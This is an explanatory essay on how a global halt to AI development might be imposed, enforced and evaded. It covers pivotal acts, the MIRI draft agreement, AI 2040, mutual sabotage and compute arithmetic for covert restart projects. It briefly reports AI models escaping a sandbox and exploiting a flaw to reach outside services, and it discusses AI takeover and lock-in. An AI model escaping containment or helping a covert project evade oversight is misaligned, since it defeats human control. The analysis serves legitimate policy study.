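# Enforcing and governing a global halt to AI development after it has been imposed

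## What a halt would stop and what it would leave in place

A global halt to AI development means that work on more capable general-purpose AI has stopped everywhere, either because someone forced the developers to stop or because governments agreed that they must. Its advocates expect sufficiently advanced AI to escape human control, possibly causing human extinction, and they doubt that researchers will learn to prevent this before somebody builds such a system. Once imposed, a halt has to be enforced from the next day, because the engineers, papers, computer files and probably many chips will still be around and could be used to produce the next generation of AI. No such halt has ever happened, so the evidence consists of arguments, models, draft agreements and the history of weapons programmes that outsiders stopped by force.

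The regime is the standing set of institutions, rules, monitoring and force that keeps a halt in place. It may include an enforcing AI, a system that detects or stops attempts to restart development. The holder of an enforcing AI is the person, company, state or body that decides what it does. Reconstitution is the rebuilding of a stopped programme from whatever survived. A covert project is an AI programme run in secret in breach of the halt. The response window is the time between the start of a covert project and the point after which nobody can respond to it.

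### The pivotal act

Much of the thinking about halts by force grew out of the idea of a pivotal act, a single action large enough to move the world off a path to AI catastrophe, such as disabling every rival AI project. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), had an article on the term from 2015, but the term caught on only around 2020 and 2021, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The article at first used "pivotal" for any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later, and its examples included a hostile AI taking over the universe. In November 2021, with the consent of the term's author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an editor restricted the term to good events, and disasters of the same size became "existential catastrophes".

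The bar is deliberately high. A cure for cancer does not meet it, because the danger from AI would be unchanged. Bombing every chip factory on Earth arguably does not meet it either, if people rebuild the factories a generation later and face the same problem.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explained why he thinks somebody would need to perform such an act. He argued that a cautious developer can only delay the danger by holding back, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the methods. He expected that two years after the leading developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one too. In his view, the leader must therefore use its AI to stop the rest while rivals are few, and the act must prevent anyone else's AI from destroying the world a year later. "Burn all GPUs" (the processors on which developers train and run AI) meets this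 test, but releasing a chatbot on social media to improve public debate does not.

He used that example to convey scale and did not advocate it. He called it a "mild overestimate" of the power required. The microscopic machines that tracked down the GPUs would have to operate in the open environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He argued that any act that passes the test requires a powerful AI, so nobody could rely on the AI being too weak to be dangerous.

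### Three routes to a halt

If one group carried out such an act, it would do so without anyone else's consent. Every rival laboratory, the governments that host them and the owners of a great deal of ruined property would lose by it, while the group would be left by default with a powerful working AI. Its own government might well try to arrest the group and use the AI for other purposes, so the first contest after the halt could be over control of the enforcing AI. If the group, or whoever displaced it, chose to keep control, the result could be lock-in, an arrangement of power or values so stable that nobody can change it.

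Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects to planning such an act as much as to carrying it out. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that a laboratory with plans to burn everyone's GPUs frightens its rivals into trying to get there first, and has to recruit people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders. He would rather see several states and companies each bring about part of the result. His example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet together with a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. His reply doesn't answer Critch's worry about fear and recruitment, but it does suggest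 that dividing the work among several states and companies would not remove the need for force.

Negotiators of an agreement backed by force would have to answer those questions in writing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed attempt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the draft that November. The draft proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would cap the size of new training runs, track chips and restrict research leading towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. People could keep using existing AI. States that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their projects. The halt would end when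 exit conditions were met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from July 2026 subtitled "Plan A", includes a shorter halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors present it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China take joint control of the chip supply, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. For most of the years in between, development slows rather than stops. According to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments let training continue under a shared, rising ceiling, pause in the mid-2030s at systems around the level of top human geniuses, set those systems to work on alignment,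 and let development resume around 2040. The scenario also sketches a longer stop, "Plan S", which a team member commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement thought might be even better than Plan A. A Semafor columnist found that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, given how much it requires of world leaders.

Under either plan, the two leading powers, the US and China, consent to the halt, and neither has suffered a defeat. The states being coerced are those that refuse to join. Working AI remains available to everyone, and the US and China also keep their engineers, their factories and most of their chips. The states best placed to run a covert project are therefore the ones in charge of the regime.

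Sabotage between states would leave a messier situation. A government that fears a rival is close to superintelligence might wreck the rival's data centres by cyberattack, covert action or missile, and perhaps suffer the same in return. The victim would resent the attack and keep its budget and engineers, and neither side would have agreed to stop or to admit inspectors. If only one side were attacked, the attacker would still have working AI and would have gained a lead without producing a halt. Third countries would carry on as before. Scher and colleagues' estimates for voluntary pauses give a rough idea of how short the delay might be. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in perhaps six months if the US paused alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the US and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere. Sabotage would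 amount to a halt only if it reached every developer, or if those still able to develop AI then agreed to stop.

### What a physical strike removes

Several inputs go into capable AI, and an attack on buildings and machines reaches only some of them.

Chips are the obvious target for a halt, since developers train a large model on thousands of specialised ones at once. Analysts usually measure the effort by training compute, the total arithmetic used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the figure they use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents,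 the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. At half that speed, 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,600 would need about two weeks.

A strike destroys only the chips the attacker can find. Most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities, each drawing the output of whole power plants, which are impossible to hide. The rest are harder to find. Alexander reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the US and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but that assumes a patient search using the manufacturers' customer records. An attacker working alone and in haste would presumably miss more. The missed chips would also matter more than before, because their owner's competitors would have lost most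 of theirs.

Chip factories are easier to find, because only a few plants can make AI chips, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Recovery from a bombing of the plants could well be faster, because the designs would survive, along with much of the workforce and any equipment makers the attacker had spared.

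A trained model is a file of weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy. A strike destroys only the copies in the buildings it hits. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, on guarded machines, so an attacker who knew where every copy was might destroy them all. Nobody could do that to models like DeepSeek-R1, whose developers released the weights for anyone to download. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training one.

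Somebody would therefore probably still have much of the frozen frontier, the capability of the best AI systems at the moment of the halt, so it matters a good deal how capable those systems were. Scher and colleagues designed their draft around limits on training. They warn that once somebody has trained an AI that can do much of the work of AI development, a regime would also have to control the use of existing models, which would be more invasive.

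No strike can remove methods that have already been published, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers described in an open paper in 2017. Methods also keep improving. This algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required has fallen threefold each year. The transformer alone reduced it by a factor of about seven.

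A shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress, since researchers test ideas by training models, but commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about how much. One estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Another thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Neither gave much evidence, and a regime that relied on the first estimate might not discover until late that it was wrong. This risk is why some proposals would create a category of restricted research, which a halt would ban or allow only under monitoring.

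Most of the people who know how to do that research would also survive, unless the attacker targeted them. Scher and colleagues think that likely only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That is few enough for a regime to keep track of them, but also few enough for one determined government to gather a useful fraction of them in one place.

A strike on data centres would wipe out a good deal of the investment in AI and might deter more. That investment is large: Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But customers would still want what AI had been doing for them, and an army that had just lost its AI would want it back more than anyone.

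### The position in December 2026

No global halt exists, but some laboratories have voluntarily paused some training for weeks at a time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI stopped again in September, after experimental models had exploited a flaw to reach outside services, and resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,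 wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research at the company continues, as UA.News notes. Deployment also continues, and The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that OpenAI was widening access to its Astra models in early December. The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks, with the next exchange due in November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to the US Treasury Secretary, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, as VOA's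 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, and Trump declared his country's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

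## How AI development could restart after a halt

A project restarting AI development after a halt would have to rely on whatever chips, weights, methods and people were still available. The time it would need to regain the level AI had reached before the halt can be partly calculated, and depends less on the number of chips than one might expect.

### The retraining calculation

Suppose that no usable weights survive, so the project has to train a frozen-frontier model again from scratch. The time it needs is:

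*training time in years = training compute needed ÷ (yearly output of the surviving chips × algorithmic gain since the halt)*

The training compute needed is the amount the original developer used. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have reduced that amount since the halt. It starts at 1 and reaches 3 once a developer can get the same result with a third of the compute.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated as of September 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. A covert project with 10,000 H100 chips would have hardware worth about $400 million, at the $40,000 per chip given in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, half the 8-bit figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and a real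 run might reach 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the project would have about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year and would need about four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

If methods improve threefold each year, a project that starts one year after the halt needs a third of the compute, and its run takes about 16 months. A project that starts after two years needs a ninth, and its run takes about five months.

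A project would therefore finish sooner if it waited for better methods before training. One that began training on the day of the halt would finish after four years, while one that waited 16 months and then trained for 11 would finish after 27 months, the earliest possible date at that rate of progress. So the absence of any large training run in the first year would be poor evidence that nobody was planning one.

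Because gains from algorithmic progress compound, even a large loss of chips causes only a modest delay. With 1,000 H100s instead of 10,000, the project would finish about two years later at the earliest. A target model that took ten times as much compute, as some models newer than Grok 4 may have, would add the same delay. Slower research makes more of a difference. If restrictions halved the speed of algorithmic progress, so that a threefold gain took two years instead of one, the project with 10,000 chips would need about 39 months instead of 27. Losing nine-tenths of its chips would then delay it by a further four years instead of two.

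All this covers only the final training run. A project would also need chips for trial runs and failed runs, as well as data and staff. Its chips would also wear out. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter guessed that GPUs mostly break after about five years of use. If that is right, 10,000 H100s can perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP over their working lives, barely more than it took to train Grok 4 with 2025 methods. That would give the project another reason to keep its chips switched off until methods improve.

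If the project has the weights of a frozen-frontier model, it can skip retraining and use its chips to improve the model. This can take relatively little computing. By DeepSeek's own figures, turning its base model V3 into the reasoning model R1 took roughly a twentieth of the chip-hours needed to train V3. Another commenter on *AI 2040* objected to the scenario's policy of publishing all research because somebody might use newly published techniques to improve publicly downloadable models to a dangerous level. Nobody has a formula for how much an existing model could be improved this way. A project with the weights would therefore start at the frontier, which the project in the example would need four years to reach without them.

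### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on standard tests of how well a model predicts the next word, and fitted a statistical model that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This means that better methods made compute about 2.8 times as effective each year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

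Later estimates are higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gain at about six times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50, using models' combined scores on many benchmarks instead of next-word prediction. The same month, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for matching a capability that somebody had already reached. It compared the first model at each level with later, cheaper models that equalled it.

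For the example of 10,000 H100s and a model on the scale of Grok 4, the choice of estimate makes an enormous difference:

| Gain per year | Basis | Training time, starting one year after the halt | Training time, starting two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | Ho and colleagues' rate at half speed | 28 months | 16 months |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 16 months | 5 months |
| 6× | Epoch's benchmark estimate | 8 months | 6 weeks |
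| 16× | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, low | 3 months | 6 days |
| 60× | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, high | 3½ weeks | 10 hours |

The catch-up rate is in principle the relevant one, since a project trying to regain the frozen frontier is catching up, but the bottom rows are probably too fast to serve as a forecast for a halt. Developers who catch up today can train their models on the output of stronger ones, and they benefit from the published work and experiments of a huge industry. A covert project could train on a stronger model's output only if it still had access to a frozen-frontier model, and after a deep halt it would have much less outside research to draw on. Ho and colleagues' rate may instead be too slow, because most of their data predates the reasoning models that developers now build with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks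 with checkable answers).

A rate measured during a boom probably overstates the rate after a halt. In the *AI 2040* discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project that gained "an OOM or two", meaning a factor of 10 to 100, in the ten years from 2030. This was part of a story, not a measurement. It equals a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 a year, far below every central estimate for the years before a halt. Even at that rate, the four-year run would take between two weeks and five months by the tenth year.

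Research restrictions would aim to push the rate down towards that level. One commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half if companies were still doing research, since overworked officials would have to judge one ambiguous paper after another. The rate also depends on what leaks, because a covert project needn't discover everything itself if the rest of the world is still publishing. This is one of the main reasons *AI 2040* would have progress come from bigger computers instead of better algorithms. By the same arithmetic, a cap on training compute goes out of date as algorithms improve.

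### How many chips could go untraced

The example's figure of 10,000 chips is illustrative. The AI Futures Project thinks the US and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would still leave many more than 10,000 untraced. The optimistic end of its range is an untraced share of 0.1 per cent.

Public information alone would fall far short of 98.5 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 machines, compiled from public sources, that probably covers only 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence. The rest of the tracing would depend on company records and government declarations. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan's "trustless" verification still requires each side to trust the other's baseline declaration of how many chips it has. The objection seems right. Inspectors can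 confirm that declared chips are where they should be, but if a state under-reported its stock from the beginning, its hidden chips would be missing from the total as well.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 10 million H100-equivalents and projected 100 million by the end of 2027. If 1.5 per cent were untraced, that would be 150,000 of the smaller stock or 1.5 million of the larger. A single project holding all the untraced chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three months with 150,000, or in ten days with 1.5 million, without any improvement in methods. In reality the chips would have many owners, and a thousand companies with 150 chips each could do much less than one government with 150,000.

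Ordinary consumer hardware adds little to these totals. Hundreds of small chips could in theory be combined to equal one H100, but Astral Codex Ten notes that communication delays and limited memory make each chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests.

Getting back to the frozen frontier is much easier than getting past it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors at increasing speed. The scenario's own Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world has some 200 million and uses about half of those for AI research. (Half a million would be 1.5 per cent of a national stock of 33 million, so the two figures are compatible.)

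One reader was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years, until about 2044, to reach superintelligence. By his reading, the scenario stops development only about a year short of that point, and the project can read everyone's published research. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. But compute alone doesn't explain the estimate. The covert project has a two-hundredth of the chips that the industry was using for research, so if progress were proportional to chips, one year of the industry's work would take it 200 years. To get from 200 years to something over ten, the team's model must give considerable weight to improving methods or to diminishing returns on chips, and nobody has measured either under a halt. The estimate could easily be several years off in either direction.

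### Rebuilding chip factories

A covert project that already has its chips can do all this without a working chip factory. It would need new factories later, to replace worn-out chips and to grow large enough to overtake everyone else.

How long rebuilding chip production takes depends on how much of the supply chain is gone. If only the factories were destroyed and the companies that equip them survived, three to five years is probably a fair guess for a country that has a working design to copy and can buy the machines. TSMC had both when it began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021, and it started volume production there late in 2024.

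Rebuilding chip production would take much longer without the equipment makers. The hardest machines to replace use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion said China has been trying to build its own since about 2019. The commenter cited a Reuters report that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in 2025, and that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028. If China meets that target, it will have taken about nine years, with state funding, experienced staff and access to parts of the existing supply chain. A country rebuilding after a halt might have none of those advantages, though if it once had such machines, it might still have the people who ran them.

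Another commenter proposed that the US and China go further and agree to destroy the factories, the lithography machines and the equipment used to make them, and to disperse the teams who know how to build them. He expected that if the agreement then collapsed and everyone raced, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train cutting-edge AI again. He gave no calculation, and when someone asked for a detailed analysis of how quickly the industry could recover, nobody could point to one. The Chinese case suggests that the lower end of his range is realistic, but recovery would take as long as the upper end only if the people were lost as well as the machines.

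A slower route is to make chips with the previous generation of lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet light and is easier to reproduce. Chinese factories already make AI chips this way. These chips are less efficient, so a project would need more of them and more electricity. But by the retraining arithmetic, even a tenfold handicap would delay it by only about two years if methods were improving threefold a year. One commenter therefore wanted a halt to shut down both generations of machines, which he thought would take new chips back to roughly the level of 2005. That would affect far more than AI, because phones, cars and hospital equipment also use such chips.

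### Which skills would fade

The proposal to disperse the teams rests on an idea that sociologists have studied in nuclear weapons design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could in some sense forget how to make the bomb. They interviewed current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories and found that designers relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. The laboratories' computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, so designers had to judge which results to believe, a skill they had learned by designing weapons and seeing them tested.

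The early history fits this account. The Soviet Union had a description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it, but both still needed years to build their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft. They did not expect this to be as hard as the original invention, because the later generation would know that the bomb works and many tools that were exotic in the 1940s are now ordinary.

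Chip-making, like bomb-making, depends on knowledge gained through practice. Making an advanced chip takes thousands of steps, and nearly all of them have to go right nearly every time, which requires engineers who have learned how a particular machine behaves. China's use of former ASML engineers suggests that such people know things the available documents don't contain. If they dispersed and grew old, much of that knowledge would probably be lost.

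Much less knowledge would be lost with AI software than with nuclear weapons. A bomb designer's drawings leave out a great deal, but a training program contains every instruction the computer needs, and a copy runs exactly as the original did. Practice is also easier to get, because a researcher with a handful of chips can train small models every day and keep much of their judgement in working order, while a nuclear weapon cannot be tested with such modest equipment. A surviving AI model could also write training code and explain it to newcomers, which nothing left behind by retired weapons designers could do.

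Skills that people can practise only at scale would still fade. These include keeping tens of thousands of chips running together for months, noticing that a run is going wrong before it has wasted weeks, and choosing a mixture of data whose effects will show only in a very large model. Few people have done this work. *AI 2040* draws a similar distinction between methods that spread easily, such as new architectures, and those that do not, such as methods that work only with a lot of compute or huge collections of training tasks. If a halt capped the size of training runs, these skills would weaken first.

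The skills needed to train frontier models would not weaken quickly during a halt. MacKenzie and Spinardi were considering the time it takes a generation of nuclear weapons designers to retire. Five years into a halt, nearly everyone who had trained a frontier model would still be of working age, though out of practice. A covert project that recruited a few of them might lose some months to rusty skills and failed training runs. After thirty years the loss of skill would be more serious, but by then better methods might have reduced the necessary scale to what a small team could manage.

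### Whether a deeper halt raises the prize

Destroying more chips and machines would slow a restart, but it could also make one more tempting. A commenter asked the AI Futures Project why its Plan A scenario didn't dismantle the chip supply chain, given how much political will it assumed the two governments had. A team member answered that doing so might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs might then be decisive, whereas under Plan A it would have no great strategic advantage because everyone else would have powerful AI running on hundreds of millions of GPUs.

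In the scenario he described, by 2040 the world has learned to live without advanced computing, and talks on how to restart AI safely are making no progress. The covert project has been improving its methods for ten years and is a few years away from fully automating AI research. He said he wasn't sure how this would turn out, and that the team's models of such projects didn't make the answer obvious.

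The commenter wasn't persuaded. He thought that if countries were frightened enough to blow up their own lithography machines, neither the US nor China would want to attempt a covert project, and he couldn't see who else could hide 100,000 GPUs. He put the chance that spies would discover such a project at over 70 per cent, and expected that the other side would then bomb it. The hidden chips would also wear out, and there would be no new ones to replace them.

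His best point was that, in a world without much advanced technology, people would notice a secret AI building the factories, robots and weapons it needed, unless it could invent something like an army of microscopic robots in a basement. Under Plan A, by contrast, the world is already full of data centres, robots and drones. A secretly built AI that was smarter than the rest could help its owner seize a few per cent of them, and would have an industrial base ready to use. By this reasoning, a deeper halt makes a covert AI more unusual but leaves it less to work with.

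Another participant replied that fear would not keep the two governments honest, because each would still gain an advantage from having slightly more powerful AI than the agreement allowed. If they thought AI very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit and then cheat on that. The commenter answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would benefit from cheating. Some do, but a regime that relied on this would depend on the honesty of the two states with the most hidden chips and the best scientists.

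With 100,000 H100s and the methods of 2025, a project could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about five months, so the reward for breaking a deep halt would not be ten years away. The model's value would depend on what AI everyone else still had. Under a halt that lets people keep using existing AI, as the draft international agreement would, retraining a frozen-frontier model would give a project no advantage over its rivals, and it would have to train a much more capable one to get ahead. If a strike had destroyed working AI everywhere else, the owner of one surviving copy of the weights and enough chips to run it would have an advantage immediately, without training anything.

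## Whether one act could be enough without a permanent regime

If an AI burned every GPU in the world and then switched itself off, the factories that made the GPUs would still be standing. One participant in the 2022 online debate over Critch's ideas objected that melting the GPUs would not be a pivotal act, because something would also have to stop people from building new ones. A rough calculation supports the objection. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's stock of AI chips will grow tenfold in under three years. At that rate the stock more than doubles each year, so over half the chips are less than a year old. Factories that continued at the same pace would replace over half of a burned stock within a year.

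Burning the GPUs once without destroying the factories might well fail the "a year later" test that Yudkowsky set in *AGI Ruin*. Destroying the factories too would probably pass, since rebuilding them would take years, but passing the test only secures the first year or so. According to the same essay, only a complete worldwide stop to both hardware and software progress would lift the time limit for solving alignment. Arbital's *Pivotal act* lists preventing hostile superintelligences among its examples and adds that in the best case this would be only temporary. It classes a world government that monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. The term was apparently meant to describe a temporary step toward something better rather than permanent enforcement.

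Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, doubts that anyone can do without a controller. He argues that stopping a misaligned AI from appearing anywhere requires somebody to constrain the world, which takes a great deal of control. Every pivotal act he knew of would ultimately create some powerful controlling structure. He thinks the same is true of successful regulation, which people often propose as the milder alternative. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly describe how a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace international anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy.

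Mayer offers two partial exceptions. One is to upload a person by copying their brain into a computer, where they could think a million times faster and make copies of themselves. The upload would not control the world at first, but Mayer expects that either it or an aligned AI eventually would. The other is an article so clear and contagious that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AI by accident. Readers' own understanding would then prevent such accidents, without a central body. Mayer accepted in the comments that the article would have to reach everyone who might build such an AI, now and in future, and that it would fail if any of them wanted to build one deliberately. Somebody would also have to keep teaching it to each new generation of researchers.

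Mayer's argument does not require the controlling structure to consist of people, or to last forever.

### Machinery that keeps working

Someone in the 2022 debate suggested that an AI could make microscopic machines that destroy GPUs, are extremely hard to eradicate and otherwise do very little. These would have advantages over an inspectorate, because nobody could bribe them or cut their budget, and no one who controlled them could turn them to other purposes. A commenter on Mayer's essay thought that something like this had been the idea all along: the system keeps melting GPUs until a better arrangement exists, and governments either accept it or cannot stop it.

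The person who received the suggestion called it cute, but expected people to get around the machines' definition of a GPU. That seems likely, since Google already trains its models on its own chips, which are not GPUs. A definition broad enough to cover every chip that does fast parallel arithmetic would include games consoles and phones, while a narrow one would fail once somebody designed a chip outside it. As methods improved, developers could also use hardware that had seemed harmless when the machines were built.

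The machines would therefore need updates, which would make them harder to secure. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* who knew hardware security argued that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack. Such a system runs on special-purpose hardware, uses code that nobody can modify, executes no outside programs and has several computers that check one another. Another commenter answered that a detector of rogue AI could not be built this way, because it would have to take in data from unsafe computers, analyse it with complicated software and accept updates to that software as AI changed.

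The second participant has the stronger argument, at least about a halt. Machinery that nobody can alter is safe from capture, but it goes out of date. Updates can keep it current, but whoever writes them controls an enforcing AI and will need staff, secrecy and a way to settle disagreements.

Switching the machinery off raises the same difficulty. The commenter on Mayer's essay pointed out that people must be able to stop it once they know how to build aligned AI, or they would lose most of what the future could offer. Whoever held the off switch would control the halt, and a thief could end it early. A timer would avoid this only if its designers could predict how long alignment research would take.

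Machinery could replace a regime entirely only if its makers described dangerous computing in terms that stayed correct for decades, and if it could detect on its own when the conditions for ending the halt had been met. A machine able to judge whether researchers had solved alignment would need at least as much expertise in the subject as they had, so its makers would have to align that machine first.

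### Sabotage whenever a project reappears

A halt might instead hold because each power expects its rivals to wreck any project it restarts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power can tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone may die if it doesn't. Each power will therefore disable a rival's threatening project, and because each knows this, none will start one.

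Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of attacks that begins with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the weights or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The attacks then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think defence is impractical. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They believe that the US and China are already in this position and need only recognise it, without lengthy treaty negotiations.

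Enforcing a halt through the threat of sabotage is attractive because nobody would have to create a world authority. Governments already have spies and missiles, and each has its own reasons to watch the others. But a state can sabotage only the projects it has found. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies requires only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. A covert project would be harder to penetrate, because its staff would know that discovery meant attack and would presumably take precautions such as leaving their phones at home.

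The projects would also get smaller. By the earlier retraining arithmetic, matching the compute used for Grok 4 within one year would take about 40,000 H100s on the day of the halt. If methods improved threefold a year, about 165 would be enough five years later. If they improved 1.5-fold a year, which may be closer to the pace under a halt, it would take about 5,300. Spies who began by watching a few enormous sites would eventually have to watch a great many ordinary buildings indefinitely.

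A government that finds an AI project may still not know whether it is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it justified an attack. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had compromised its systems, and so overrate its chances in a war.

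The gentler attacks might also stop working. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect large projects with state backing to have much better security than today's companies. If these projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable. A government that could no longer covertly sabotage a training run would have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting the run finish.

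Hendrycks and colleagues have answers to some of this. They propose that states publish their escalation ladders, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defence kept both superpowers vulnerable. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site's code and report only whether it complies. They also propose joint off-switches, and chip tracking to keep hardware away from terrorists and small hostile states. These are sensible additions, but a world that adopted all of them would have most of a regime, with rival intelligence services doing the work of a common inspectorate.

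Without such additions, repeated sabotage could sustain a halt only if dangerous projects stayed large enough to find and fragile enough to damage, and if governments remained willing to attack repeatedly on doubtful evidence. One successful attack would not be enough. The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, damaged Iran's enrichment programme without ending it. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give way to better relations, during which several states would jointly supervise AI systems as they slowly improve their successors.

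### Buying time for a second step

An act that only delays everyone else could still be enough if somebody used the delay to remove the danger. The most ambitious version relies on whole-brain emulation, the technology behind Mayer's uploads. Arbital describes a limited AI that uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of research would take less than four days. A commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* preferred emulation to melting GPUs and proposed running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. If this worked, the halt might need to last only weeks, which would leave little time for a regime to form.

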